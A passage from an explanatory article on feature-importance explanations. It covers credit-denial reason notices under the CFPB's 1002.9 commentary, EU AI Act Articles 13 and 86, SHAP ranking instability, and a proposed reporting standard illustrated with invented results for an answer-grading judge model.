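The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on these rules, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires lenders to disclose the principal reasons and to describe accurately the factors they actually considered or scored. It sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. A notice can name a factor, such as "length of residence", without explaining how it counted against the applicant. Lenders therefore don't need to report the size or share of each factor's contribution, but they need to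 know which factors were the principal reasons.

The commentary accepts several ways to choose the reasons in a scoring system. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants at or just above the pass mark, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Methods that give substantially similar results to either one are also acceptable. Suppose the pass mark is 74 and a rejected applicant has 50 points:

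| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the pass mark | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 30 | 45 | 50 |
| Income | 20 | 30 | 45 |

This applicant is 15 points short on credit history and 10 on income when compared with applicants who barely passed. Compared with all applicants, the shortfalls are 20 and 25, so income becomes the larger one. In a scorecard that adds up points, these shortfalls are marginal Shapley values with the sign reversed. The two comparisons, both allowed under US rules, use different reference distributions.

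Splitting a feature could also change which reasons the notice lists. Suppose an applicant is 40 points short on credit history and 15 points short on each of four other factors. If the lender records credit history as five features, each 8 points short, a list of the top four would leave credit history out. The commentary says lenders may not omit a principal reason, so they should group closely related features before choosing what to disclose.

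### Articles 13 and 86 of the EU AI Act

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to give information to deployers, the organisations that use the systems. The systems must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 86 gives individuals a right to an explanation of decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that they believe have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Deployers must explain the role of the AI system and "the main elements of the decision taken", according to the current text on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk page, *Article 86*. This right applies only to high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, such as those for credit scoring, except those for critical infrastructure.

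The two articles now have different start dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed Article 13 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Systems already in use before the date that applies to them are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

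Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the amended timetable reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which postpones other parts of the Act. It is less clear whether anyone can use it yet, because the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. Read literally, the exemption for existing systems covers the whole Act, including Article 86.

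Until then, people may get more from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, describes a case in which an algorithm rated someone too financially unreliable for a phone contract. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the company had to explain intelligibly "the procedure and principles" that actually produced the result. BEUC argues that the same standard should apply to Article 86.

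An explanation of the main elements of a decision and the procedure behind it does not have to include percentages or a complete ranking. *The Attribution Impossibility* nevertheless argues that Article 13 requires providers to disclose unstable rankings. It treats the instability as a "known and foreseeable circumstance" under Article 13(3)(b)(ii), which it describes as covering risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. In the Act as adopted in 2024, the wording about those risks is in point (iii), and point (ii) concerns circumstances that affect a system's accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Neither point mentions feature rankings.

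The argument is plausible if the provider supplies a ranking that deployers use to explain decisions, because an unstable ranking could mislead the people affected. It is much weaker if the provider supplies no ranking, because the paper's theorem is about explanations and doesn't show that the predictions are unreliable. Disclosing the instability is good practice in either case, but the Act doesn't explicitly require it.

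### A reason that is true of the deployed model

The same paper gives the example of a credit model that uses income and debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated. Across 20 retrained models, SHAP might rank income first in about half. *The Attribution Impossibility* concludes that whether a refusal notice names income as the main reason is a matter of chance.

However, the notice is true if the model used to refuse the applicant relied mainly on income. US rules support this view, because the stated reasons must describe factors that the lender's own system scored. According to the CFPB, disclosing the key factors behind the applicant's general credit score isn't enough, even if the lender used that score.

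Averaging explanations over many models could put income on the notice even if the deployed model ignores it, and lenders are not allowed to list a factor that their system never scored. The lender can also test a reason, such as the applicant's debt ratio, by changing its value and running the deployed model again, which isn't possible with an average of explanations.

If the deployed model uses both features, the lender can list both. Under the commentary, lenders don't have to rank the principal reasons, so reordering them affects the notice only if one drops off the list.

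Retraining can also change the decision itself. If half of the retrained models would have approved the applicant, the refusal depended on chance, and a more stable explanation would hide this. The lender should then check how many equally accurate models would have made the same decision, which is a separate question from why the deployed model refused the applicant.

### A reporting standard

An importance report should include whatever readers need to rule out the other meanings its numbers could have. For the judge, it could look like this, with invented test results:

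| What to report | Why readers need it | Example for the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Object explained | Scores can describe one model, a training procedure or the world | The choices of version 1 of the judge |
| Output scale | Log-odds, probabilities and losses can give different ratios | Log-odds of picking the first answer at temperature 1 |
| Units and feature list | Weights depend on units, and shares depend on how features are divided | Correctness, length in hundreds of words, and formatting |
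| Reference distribution | An effect depends on what the analyst compares it with | Pairs of answers that are otherwise alike |
| Absolute anchor | Large and tiny effects can have the same shares | Correctness raises the chance of being picked from 50% to 88% |
| Intervals | Readers need to know how precise the scores are and what the analyst repeated | 95% intervals from resampling 2,000 pairs |
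| Ties | A sorted list puts features in order even when the evidence doesn't | No order given if the interval for the difference includes zero |
| Models and prompts | The result may change with retraining or new wording | Three paraphrased prompts, no other judges |

If the ratios are accurate, one anchor is enough to recover the missing sizes. For example, if shuffling the top feature raises Model A's loss by 0.42 and the two features' shares are 70% and 30%, then shuffling the other feature raises the loss by 0.42 × 30/70 = 0.18. The anchor has to be in units that mean something outside the report, so another percentage of total importance won't work. An analyst who can observe only the judge's choices can still provide an anchor by counting how often the judge picks the correct answer.

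If the interval for the difference in importance between two features includes zero, the features may be equally important, or there may be too little data to tell them apart. The report should therefore give the interval, and call the features tied only when every difference within it is too small to matter to its readers.

### Rewriting a claim about the judge

Consider this sentence, based on the judge's weights of 2, 1 and 0.5:

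> Correctness determines 57% of the judge's decisions and matters twice as much as length, so the judge mainly rewards quality.

The 57% is the weight for correctness divided by the sum of the weights, not the percentage of decisions that correctness settles. If every pair differed by one unit on all three features and the judge chose without noise, correctness would settle every decision. The figure also depends on the unit of length. If length is measured in tens of words, its weight is 0.1, the share for correctness rises to 77%, and correctness counts 20 times as much as length instead of twice as much. The conclusion about quality doesn't follow either, since the judge favours a wrong answer over a correct one if the wrong answer is more than 200 words longer and the formatting is the same.

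With the invented test results, the analyst could instead write:

> In 2,000 pairs, with our standard prompt at temperature 1, version 1 of the judge treated correctness as worth about 200 extra words (95% interval 180 to 220). It picked the correct answer 88% of the time when the answers were otherwise alike. Three paraphrased prompts gave values from 170 to 230 words. We did not test other judges.

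The 200-word figure stays the same if the analyst changes the unit of length or splits formatting into headings and lists. The 88% measures how strongly the judge responds to correctness at this temperature.

Some data would support only a weaker claim. If the analyst had recorded which answer was longer but not by how much, and the judge chose without noise, the report could state only that correctness outweighed length and formatting combined.
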